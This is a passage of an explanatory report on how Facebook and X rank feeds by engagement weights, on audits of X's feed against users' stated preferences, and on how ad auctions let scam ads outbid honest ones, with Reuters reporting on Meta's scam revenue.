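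The angry reaction was a particularly confusing signal. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click it to show dislike, but the ranking system treated the click as a reason to show more posts of the same kind. "Haha" was also confusing, because people in Myanmar took it as an insult on serious posts, according to an internal note from 2019.

Staff proposed lower weights for some reactions in 2019, but Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute because it was reluctant to distinguish between emotions. Later research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. According to a July 2020 document quoted by Metz, staff also asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

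Other weights also caused problems. A one-character comment used to count as much as 15 likes, so people typed a full stop to push posts up the feed, until Facebook stopped counting such comments in 2020. Live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

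In 2019 a data scientist also discovered that a post's score had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which was enough to bury a post with 400 points but would leave one with a billion at the top of the feed.

### Publishers and parties adapt

Falling traffic gave publishers good reason to work out what the new ranking rewarded. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the measurement firm Comscore showing that traffic to BuzzFeed fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and traffic to Breitbart by 46 per cent. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 13,000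 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they felt the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

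These accounts are reasonable evidence that some publishers and parties adapted to the change, although they don't show how many did. They come from several countries and fit the incentives the change created, and the Polish team admitted to something unflattering. But the sources had an interest in the outcome. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, and a party that attacks its rivals may be glad to blame an algorithm. Facebook's researchers also didn't measure the parties' posts before and after the change.

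Hagey and Horwitz also cite an analysis by the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. The conflict could easily explain much of the rise.

### Correlations with anger and misinformation

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic political posts, low-quality news, and posts containing political or health misinformation. Other researchers found a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent content among reshares. These correlations show which posts were likely to benefit from a high weight on angry reactions or reshares, but not how many more people saw them because of that weight.

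Metz describes a November 2018 memo that found that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also got more clicks. The analysis was extended to 13 other publishers. Outrage may have attracted readers, but a link that more people open will also collect more negative comments. The memo is stronger evidence that publishers could profit from outrage than that the 2018 change created the outrage.

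In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users also said the quality of their feeds had fallen. These surveys measure benefit more directly than the other evidence, but they don't isolate the cause. One part of the change seems to have helped, since people found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

### Tests of lower weights

The best evidence that the weights spread misinformation comes from tests of a component called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in a person's feed if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Hagey and Horwitz report that in early tests, weakening this component for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. The reports don't give the size of the effect.

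Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal staff plan, proposed going further by removing the component for all posts in countries at risk of violence, because the company's software missed much of the political content there. The experiment would run for a month and include two other changes meant to slow chains of reshares. Three per cent of the experiment's population would be spread across the test groups, and one per cent would be in a control group. The plan refers to "proven effects on misinformation" from the earlier launch but contains no new results.

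According to an April 2020 staff memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version proposed by the integrity team, but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for valuable interaction, but the metric now limited a proposal to reduce harm.

Cutting the angry reaction's weight to zero apparently involved no such trade-off. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook didn't change. They give no effect sizes and don't say whether the company used a control group or whether users reported fewer posts. Facebook also changed the weights of other reactions and stopped counting very short comments in the same round, so those changes may have contributed.

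The small number of angry reactions helps explain why activity held steady. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At the earlier weight of 1.5, anger contributed about 0.6 billion points, less than 1 per cent of the total from these three signals. Cutting the weight could still affect the spread of misinformation because angry reactions were concentrated on the posts most likely to contain it.

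### Facebook's reply and the time people spent

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to the broadest accusations, and none of the internal findings described here measures MSI's effect on polarisation. But Stone's reply doesn't address the narrower finding that a component of MSI helped spread false posts. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three versions before launch.

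Some press coverage also drew criticism. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* presents the five-point weight as an ordinary engineering judgement about a new signal rather than a decision to promote anger. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former Facebook integrity employee explains why the leaked posts are easy to misread. A worried employee's comment on an internal message board is much weaker evidence than a controlled test, even if both appear in the same set of documents.

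The strongest evidence of Facebook's good intentions is that it expected the change to reduce time on the platform. Zuckerberg predicted this publicly in January 2018, and tests in August 2018 confirmed it. Facebook also claimed in its results for late 2017 that it had cut use by about 50 million hours a day (Facebook (2018)), or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users, but that claim concerns earlier changes, such as showing fewer viral videos.

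An internal note from November 2019, described by Metz, lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose during 2018, whereas the August tests found that people spent less time on Facebook. The tests may have covered a different period, or people may have spent more time on the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook. Less time doesn't necessarily mean less engagement. The same tests produced results the company needed, since MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

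The gains didn't last everywhere. By April 2018, optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and Facebook later put more recommended video back into feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

### Ranking signals since 2021

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive topics such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

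The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has since disclosed more about its use of surveys. In its 2026 account of Reels, discussed in the first section, Meta explains how viewers' answers about their interests help rank short videos. That account covers only one product and does not include a list of weights like the one X has published.

Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Meta told its ranking teams in January 2025 to stop penalising misinformation. The report relies on unnamed sources and an internal document. If it is right, a false post that would have scored 600 on engagement and been demoted to 300 now keeps all 600 points, even if Meta hasn't changed the engagement weights.

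## X: published engagement weights and two audits of the feed

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, publishes the weights it uses to rank posts, so anyone can work out why a post that starts an argument may rank above one that people simply like. Facebook's weights became public only through leaked documents. Two research teams have compared X's feed with what its users say they want or value. Both found a gap, though they studied older versions of the feed than the one X published in 2026.

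### How the For You feed is built

For You, X's default feed, mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't. X ranks both kinds with a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, according to the notes to its May 2026 code release (X, 2026). X's engineers adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

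*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the larger release that followed in August, describes what happens when someone opens the app. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Another, Phoenix, searches for other promising posts with a dual encoder, the kind of model behind Google's RankEmbed. The vector representing the person combines a lasting profile with recent activity, so an argument in the morning can affect which posts are candidates that afternoon.

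Together these sources produce a few thousand candidates. For each one, the transformer makes about 60 predictions, such as the probability that this person will like the post, reply to it or report it, and the number of seconds they will spend looking at it. A post's score depends on the person's history but not on the other candidates, so X can store the scores for three minutes and reuse them if the person refreshes the feed.

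X then combines the predictions into a weighted score and makes several adjustments:

- It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the person doesn't follow. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same discount.
- It reduces the scores of further posts by the same author. After n earlier posts the multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, so the second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent.
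- It can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the 15th or 16th place, which gives the post a chance to collect some engagement.
- It spreads out posts that are too similar to one another.

The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, because a later check removes some that break rules or look like spam.

Before the August release, X let outside researchers train and run Phoenix, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. The company said publishing them would help spammers. Readers can therefore learn more from the code about how posts are ordered than about why a particular post is missing.

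### The weights of August 2026

X released the weights on 13 August 2026. The table shows the main ones, taken from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), which copied them from the code two days later. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the same values for likes, replies, follows, reposts and copied links.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
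| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. People rarely copy links, so without a large weight, the predicted probability of copying one would barely affect the score. For example, a 0.0005 probability of a copied link would add 0.01 to the score, while a 0.10 probability of a like would add 0.05.

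Suppose the model makes these predictions for one person and two posts, and ignore all the other actions for now.

| | Agreeable post | Argued-over post |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 |
| Reply | 0.002 × 5 = 0.010 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.150 |
| Report | 0.00005 × −234 = −0.012 | 0.0001 × −234 = −0.023 |
| Score | 0.048 | 0.137 |

The argued-over post scores much higher, although this person is five times as likely to like the agreeable post and half as likely to report it. Nearly all of the argued-over post's score comes from a 3 per cent chance of a reply, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The agreeable post would score higher only if the weight on replies fell below about 1.85.

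A higher chance of negative feedback could also reverse the order. The argued-over post would rank lower if its report probability rose from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,100, or if the person were 0.2 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on it than on the other post. When Twitter first published its weights in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their own feeds. But someone who writes an angry reply without tapping "not interested" gives the model only an example of a reply.

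### Predictions and counts

Soon after the August release, people began to claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. They wrongly assumed that X counts the likes and reports a post has already received. If it did, a post with 1,000 likes and three reports would score 500 − 702 = −202, and a few hostile users could bury almost any post.

The formula uses probabilities for one viewer instead. If the model estimates that a person has a 20 per cent chance of liking this post and a one in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the two terms are 0.1 and −0.002, and the post does well in that person's feed. The same post may score much lower for someone else. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that organised reporting could still hurt a post in other ways, such as by influencing X's training data or triggering its moderation systems.

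The ratio of the weights still shows how X trades one kind of expected behaviour against another, even though no single report deducts 234 points. Raising the predicted chance of a report by a tenth of a percentage point lowers a post's score by 0.234, as much as a 46.8 per cent chance of a like would add. If the predictions are accurate, they also match the real frequencies when averaged over many viewers.

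The weights also change. Mick, a user who follows each release, found in a late-2026 post, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid-October and −55.72 in the latest version. The first two changes each increased the size of the penalty by exactly 10 per cent. The weight on a like had risen to 0.708. If the weights on replies and reports stayed the same, the agreeable post in the example would now score 0.069 and the argued-over post 0.141, so the argued-over post would still rank higher.

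### Comparing the feed with a chronological one

The weights show what X rewards, but not how often divisive posts reach the top of users' feeds or whether users mind. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, using data from February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

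Participants then rated all the tweets, up to 20 each, in random order. They judged what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it attacked the other side, and reported how they felt about each side after reading it. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so comparing against the chronological feed let the researchers measure what the algorithm added.

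The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied in the chronological feed. Researchers usually consider a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

| Outcome | Personalised feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
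| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

In the personalised feed, 62 per cent of the political tweets expressed anger and 46 per cent attacked a political opponent. In the chronological feed, the shares were 52 and 38 per cent.

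Readers felt slightly happier with the personalised feed, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its algorithms on how well they brought people back.

The last two rows are the most important for user benefit. People wanted the personalised feed's tweets only a little more than the chronological ones, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that personalisation increased the time people spent on the site. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. This is fairly direct evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge for politics, but not that the algorithm served people worse overall.

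The researchers tested 26 outcomes, and the significant results remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the readers. However, the participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent in the survey.

People who feel worse about political opponents right after reading a tweet may also not feel that way for long. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. But that experiment could not measure whether rankings change what people write. If years of engagement ranking had led users to post angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too, and comparing the two feeds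 would understate the algorithm's effect.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also worked out what each participant's feed would have looked like if it were based on which tweets they said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the 20 or so, breaking ties at random.

The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the personalised one, and readers felt happier about its tweets. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side, apparently because readers objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side.

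This side effect matters because the engagement algorithm had been showing people more tweets from political opponents. These made up 11 per cent of political tweets in the chronological feed and 16 per cent in the personalised one. Ranking by stated preference would undo this increase, which may make people more comfortable but less aware of what their opponents think. The algorithm presumably showed some of these tweets because they provoked people, so removing them might not reduce understanding much.

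The researchers reduced the problem with a small change: when two tweets had the same stated preference, they favored the one that didn't attack either side. Hostile tweets became much rarer, and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. This rule had a lot of influence because ties are very common with only three possible answers and about 20 tweets. Half of the tweets had already been selected by the engagement ranking, whereas a platform choosing from thousands of posts might also find civil posts by opponents that readers would welcome.

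Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the study could not measure whether people would have spent less time on it or come back less often. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* comes closer to that question with an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was better spent with the second kind, and they were more willing to pay for the service and to use it again. Their greater willingness to return fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the considered side decides whether to return, but intentions are weaker evidence than behavior.

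Asking people about single posts may also miss part of what they want. A person could say "yes" to each of 20 posts about the same scandal and still think the feed is bad. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between news that draws engagement and news that an ideal feed would put first. In describing that ideal feed, they considered its overall balance, such as between trustworthiness and relevance or between different points of view.

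### Users' values and the posts X promotes

The second audit asked people about their general values rather than about individual posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, hedonism and security, from a standard theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. An extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and recorded which of those posts reached the For You feed. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

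The researchers estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion. They then compared the order of the values in the feed with their order in each person's answers, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a person ranked four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, security, and the feed promoted them in the order security, tradition, caring, nature. The differences are 2, 2, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 18, and ρ is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8.

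Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15, which is weak and closer to no relation than to a reversal. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but X tended to select posts from those accounts that expressed other values.

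| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second, preregistered study, the figure for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. There is therefore stronger evidence that X's feed runs against Democrats' values than that it runs against everyone's.

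Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of the gap. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to posts in order to object. X learns from these replies to show them more such posts, which leads to more objections. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the likes, reposts and replies in the study, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like (13.5 compared with 0.5), according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*.

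In a rough calculation where 6.8 per cent of actions are replies and the rest are likes, weighting a reply 27 times as heavily as a like gives replies about two thirds of the weighted total. At the August 2026 ratio of ten, they would account for about 42 per cent.

However, the data on replies are limited. Over 24 hours, the extension recorded 31,536 post views by 1,023 people, but only 961 usable likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the correlations in the table's last row are based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger study that tests the mechanism causally.

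Other explanations also fit the results. X promoted posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and protecting nature. If it did so for everyone, Democrats would probably see a larger mismatch even without individual feedback loops, because fewer of them put tradition and security first. The team also found that posts popular across the platform matched Republicans' values better. A model trained on everybody's behaviour could learn that pattern even from people who never argue. The data come from the last weeks before a presidential election, when the feed may have been unusually combative.

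Stanford's summary of the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the data when it reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, likes and reposts were far more common than replies, and both matched people's values. If the researchers are right, the problem is that X gives so much weight to replies, which did not match those values.

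The questionnaire also has limits, because someone who values caring above all may still want to read about crime in their city, and the study would count this as a mismatch. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about actual tweets, but their participants' answers may have reflected momentary irritation. The studies have complementary strengths and weaknesses, so it is notable that both found X promoting posts at odds with what users had told the researchers, even if the effects were modest.

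Some of the same researchers also built a browser extension that re-ranks a person's feed by the values they choose. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up such feeds, and the new order did not correlate with X's engagement ranking. Epstein acknowledged to 404 Media that a feed like this could also become an echo chamber (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The risk resembles the one in the stated-preference test, except that people would shut out unfamiliar values instead of opponents' posts.

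### X's changes to replies

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation about replies. In a response quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), and that X had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. In July 2026, X therefore gave predicted replies to friends' posts what he called a 15-fold boost. He claimed this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data or definition that would let others check the figure.

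According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one. The weight becomes 20, a fourfold increase rather than a "15-fold" one. A reply to a stranger's post still has a weight of 5, ten times that of a like.

The boost moves a friend's post up more when the reader is likely to reply to it. If the agreeable post in the earlier example came from a friend, its score would rise from 0.048 to 0.078. The argued-over post, from a stranger, would score 0.102 after the 25 per cent discount and would still come first. But if the friend's post had a 1 per cent chance of a reply instead of 0.2 per cent, it would score 0.238 and come first. The boost can therefore place friends' conversations above strangers' provocative posts, but it does much less for a friend's holiday photo that people like without replying.

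Scoring a post higher when its author and the reader follow each other does not help when friends are the ones arguing. The score of a post they argued over would rise from 0.137 to 0.587 if they followed each other. Facebook's points for comments between friends had the same weakness.

Mick reports that X has since added a Grok-based check that labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies will no longer count towards the rank of a post that has it. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. The label might catch a post that ends "Agree or disagree? Comment below!", but it is less likely to catch a politician's sincere statement that infuriates half its readers, which is closer to what Epstein and colleagues had in mind.

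### What reading time could fix

Another option is to rely less on replies and more on reading time, which offers some evidence about nearly everyone. In Epstein and colleagues' data, all the usable likes, reposts and replies in a day came from 149 of 1,023 people, so a model trained on such actions learns mainly from an active minority.

X already gives reading time some influence through the weight of 0.004 per second. A long, informative post might have a 3 per cent chance of a like, a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply and almost no chance of a report. Those actions add only 0.02 to its score. If the predicted reading time is 45 seconds and enters the formula in plain seconds, it adds 0.18, for a total of 0.20. The argued-over post scores 0.137 plus 0.032 for eight seconds of reading, or 0.169, and ranks second.

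The same approach could improve retrieval. Engineers could train the dual encoder on posts that people read for a long time, or read to the end, instead of only on posts they liked or replied to. Someone who reads about astronomy every evening but never likes or replies to a post would then see more posts about it.

Ranking by reading time would remove the extra reward for posts that provoke replies, but it would still reward posts that people find hard to stop reading, including arguments. If the person in the example spent 16 seconds or more on the argued-over post, perhaps rereading it in disbelief, it would move back into first place. Milli and colleagues discuss research suggesting that passive signals such as lingering are especially likely to capture automatic reactions, because lingering requires no decision, while a reply takes at least some thought.

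Predicting whether people finish a post would let a 20-word post compete with a long one. But it would also favour short posts, which people can finish almost without meaning to, and writers could respond by saving the point for the last line. YouTube had similar problems with watch time and turned to surveys.

X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, but none of the weights listed in *X published the real rules of reach* applies to survey answers. The weighted signal closest to a stated preference is "not interested", which has a negative weight.

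## Advertising: ranking by expected revenue from clicks

In an ad auction, the advertiser decides what a click is worth and pays for it, whereas X's engineers choose what a reply is worth. A fraudster who makes money from each click can therefore outbid an honest business. Internal documents from Meta suggest this happens on a very large scale. Experiments at Bing and Google show that poor search results and poor ads can also cost a platform money in the long run, although a short test may show a gain.

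### From a bid to a ranking

When someone searches or scrolls, the platform runs an auction among the ads that could fill a space. Advertisers often bid an amount per click, but most impressions don't lead to a click. To compare the bids, the platform multiplies each one by the predicted probability that this person will click:

expected revenue per 1,000 impressions = 1,000 × bid × P(click)

An ad that bids $1.00 per click and has a 2 per cent chance of a click has an expected revenue of $20 per thousand impressions. One that bids $3.00 but has only a 0.5 per cent chance would bring in $15, so it ranks lower. This gives users some protection, because an advertiser with an irrelevant ad has to bid far more to reach the top.

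Engineers train the click model on past impressions and clicks, much as LinkedIn trains its feed model. The inputs typically include the ad, the search or page, the device and the person's past behaviour. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) quotes Google witness Omkar Muralidharan confirming that models labelled PCTR and PCVR feed predictions into Google's ad auction and learn from user interactions. The labels presumably stand for predicted click-through rate and predicted conversion rate, where a conversion is a purchase or other action the advertiser wants.

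Ranking ads by expected revenue requires accurate click probabilities, whereas sorting a feed by a single prediction requires only the right order. Suppose ad A bids $1.00 per click and has a true click rate of 2 per cent, while ad C bids $4.00 and has a true rate of 0.6 per cent. C should rank first because its expected revenue is $24 per thousand impressions, compared with $20 for A. A model that predicted 3 per cent for A and 0.6 per cent for C would still order their click rates correctly, but it would put A's expected revenue at $30 and show A instead.

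Platforms also add quality terms, because the bid and the click rate leave out what happens after the click. Google considers how relevant an ad is to the search and how useful the page behind it is. Meta adds an amount for quality to the expected value of the bid, and lowers it when people hide an ad or when the ad uses sensational language. In simplified form:

score = bid × P(click) + quality

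The platform has to express quality in money, and it has to estimate it from evidence such as ratings, hidden ads and complaints.

### How a scam outbids an honest ad

Suppose two investment ads, one of them a scam, compete for the same space, and each advertiser pays the price shown for every click. The scam ad gets more clicks because the scammer can promise any return. One in 100 people who click on it loses $200.

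| Per 1,000 impressions | Honest ad | Scam |
|---|---|---|
| Price per click | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Click-through rate | 2% | 3% |
| Clicks | 20 | 30 |
| Revenue for the platform | $20 | $45 |
| Users' losses | $0 | $60 |

The platform earns $25 more by showing the scam, and without a quality term nothing in the score subtracts the $60. Users' losses even help the scam rank higher, because the scam takes an average of $2.00 per click and can bid up to that amount and still profit. If it took $400 from each victim, it could bid up to $4.00.

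Subtracting even part of the users' expected loss would change the order. If the platform subtracted λ dollars for every dollar it expected users to lose, the scam would score 45 − 60λ dollars, which is below the honest ad's $20 once λ exceeds about 0.42. With the full loss subtracted, the scam would score −$15, and leaving the space empty would be better (a later section covers models for deciding when to show no ad).

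Predicting the loss is much harder than predicting the click. The platform records a click at once, but a victim may take weeks to discover the fraud and may never report it. At the rates in the example, the platform needs about 33,000 impressions to record 1,000 clicks, but 3.3 million to receive 1,000 fraud reports, even if every victim complains.

Charging for purchases instead of clicks does not remove the problem. Lewis, Rao and Reiley describe click-through rate as only an intermediate proxy even for what the advertiser wants, and many advertisers now bid for conversions, such as purchases. This discourages an honest shop from paying for misleading ads that attract clicks but no sales. But a fraudster's conversion is a victim's payment, so a model trained on conversions could learn to find the people most likely to pay the fraudster.

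### Scam advertising on Meta

On 6 November 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, who had also reported on Facebook's 2018 ranking change. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it with later articles in the series. The investigation draws on internal Meta documents that date from 2021 to 2025 and come from the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to the copy in Gulf Times, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

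In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that includes illegal casinos and banned medical products. A narrower group of "higher risk" ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion of them a day. These figures imply about $1.28 per 1,000 impressions, far below the $45 in the example, so the revenue comes from the large number of impressions.

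Meta's systems had flagged many of these advertisers, but the company banned them only if it was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. A simple rule shows how cautious that is. If q is the probability of fraud, H the harm from leaving a fraudster active and C the cost of banning an honest advertiser, a ban is worthwhile when

q · H > (1 − q) · C

At a threshold of 0.95, the two sides are equal when C is 19 times H. A company that chose its threshold this way would treat one mistaken ban as 19 times as bad as one missed fraudster. Meta may have had other reasons for the figure, such as doubts about the accuracy of its predictions. If the predictions were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers assigned a 90 per cent probability of fraud would be fraudsters, and all ten could keep advertising.

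Meta charged these suspected fraudsters more, through what it called "penalty bids". Reuters does not give the formula, but the earlier example can show how such a penalty works. Suppose the prices in the table are maximum bids and, as is common in auctions, the winner pays only as much per click as it needs to stay ahead. The scam then needs to pay just $0.67 a click to match the honest ad's $20.

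| Penalty on the scam's score | Winner | Price per click | Revenue per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scam | $0.67 | $20 |
| Cut by 50% | Scam | $1.33 | $40 |
| Cut by 60% | Honest ad | $0.90 | $18 |

A mild penalty halves the scam's profit per click but doubles what the platform earns from it, while a slightly stronger one keeps the scam out. This fits the financial effect described in Meta's documents, where the company would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from those it sold. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the penalty probably kept out some scams.

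The documents also say that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta personalises ads according to users' interests. A click model would produce this result without anyone intending it. If a person's click raises the model's predicted click rate for similar ads from 3 to 6 per cent, the scam's score for that person doubles from $45 to $90. The people who see the most scams may therefore be those who find them most convincing, although Reuters does not report the size of the effect.

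### Limits on enforcement, and Meta's reply

Meta also limited how much revenue enforcement could cost it. According to a February document, the team vetting advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $135 million. That limit, which also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake, was less than 2 per cent of what Meta had projected it would earn from scams and banned goods in half a year. Facebook had similarly been reluctant to accept losses in "meaningful social interactions" when staff proposed changes to reduce misinformation.

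Stone said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the documents a selective view and the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

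A fall in reports is encouraging but an imperfect measure of how many people lose money, because people may stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. Safety staff estimated in 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received from users each week about fraudsters sending messages. That estimate did not cover reports about ads.

The best evidence that Meta could have reduced the problem faster is a second Reuters investigation, published in December 2025. Meta's advertising revenue from China was more than $18 billion in 2024, and about 19 per cent of it came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut this share to 9 per cent in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had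 told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. The comparison has no control group, and the share might have risen anyway as fraudsters adapted.

Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent in 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. In one internal document, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to another, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost.

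### The lawsuits of 2026

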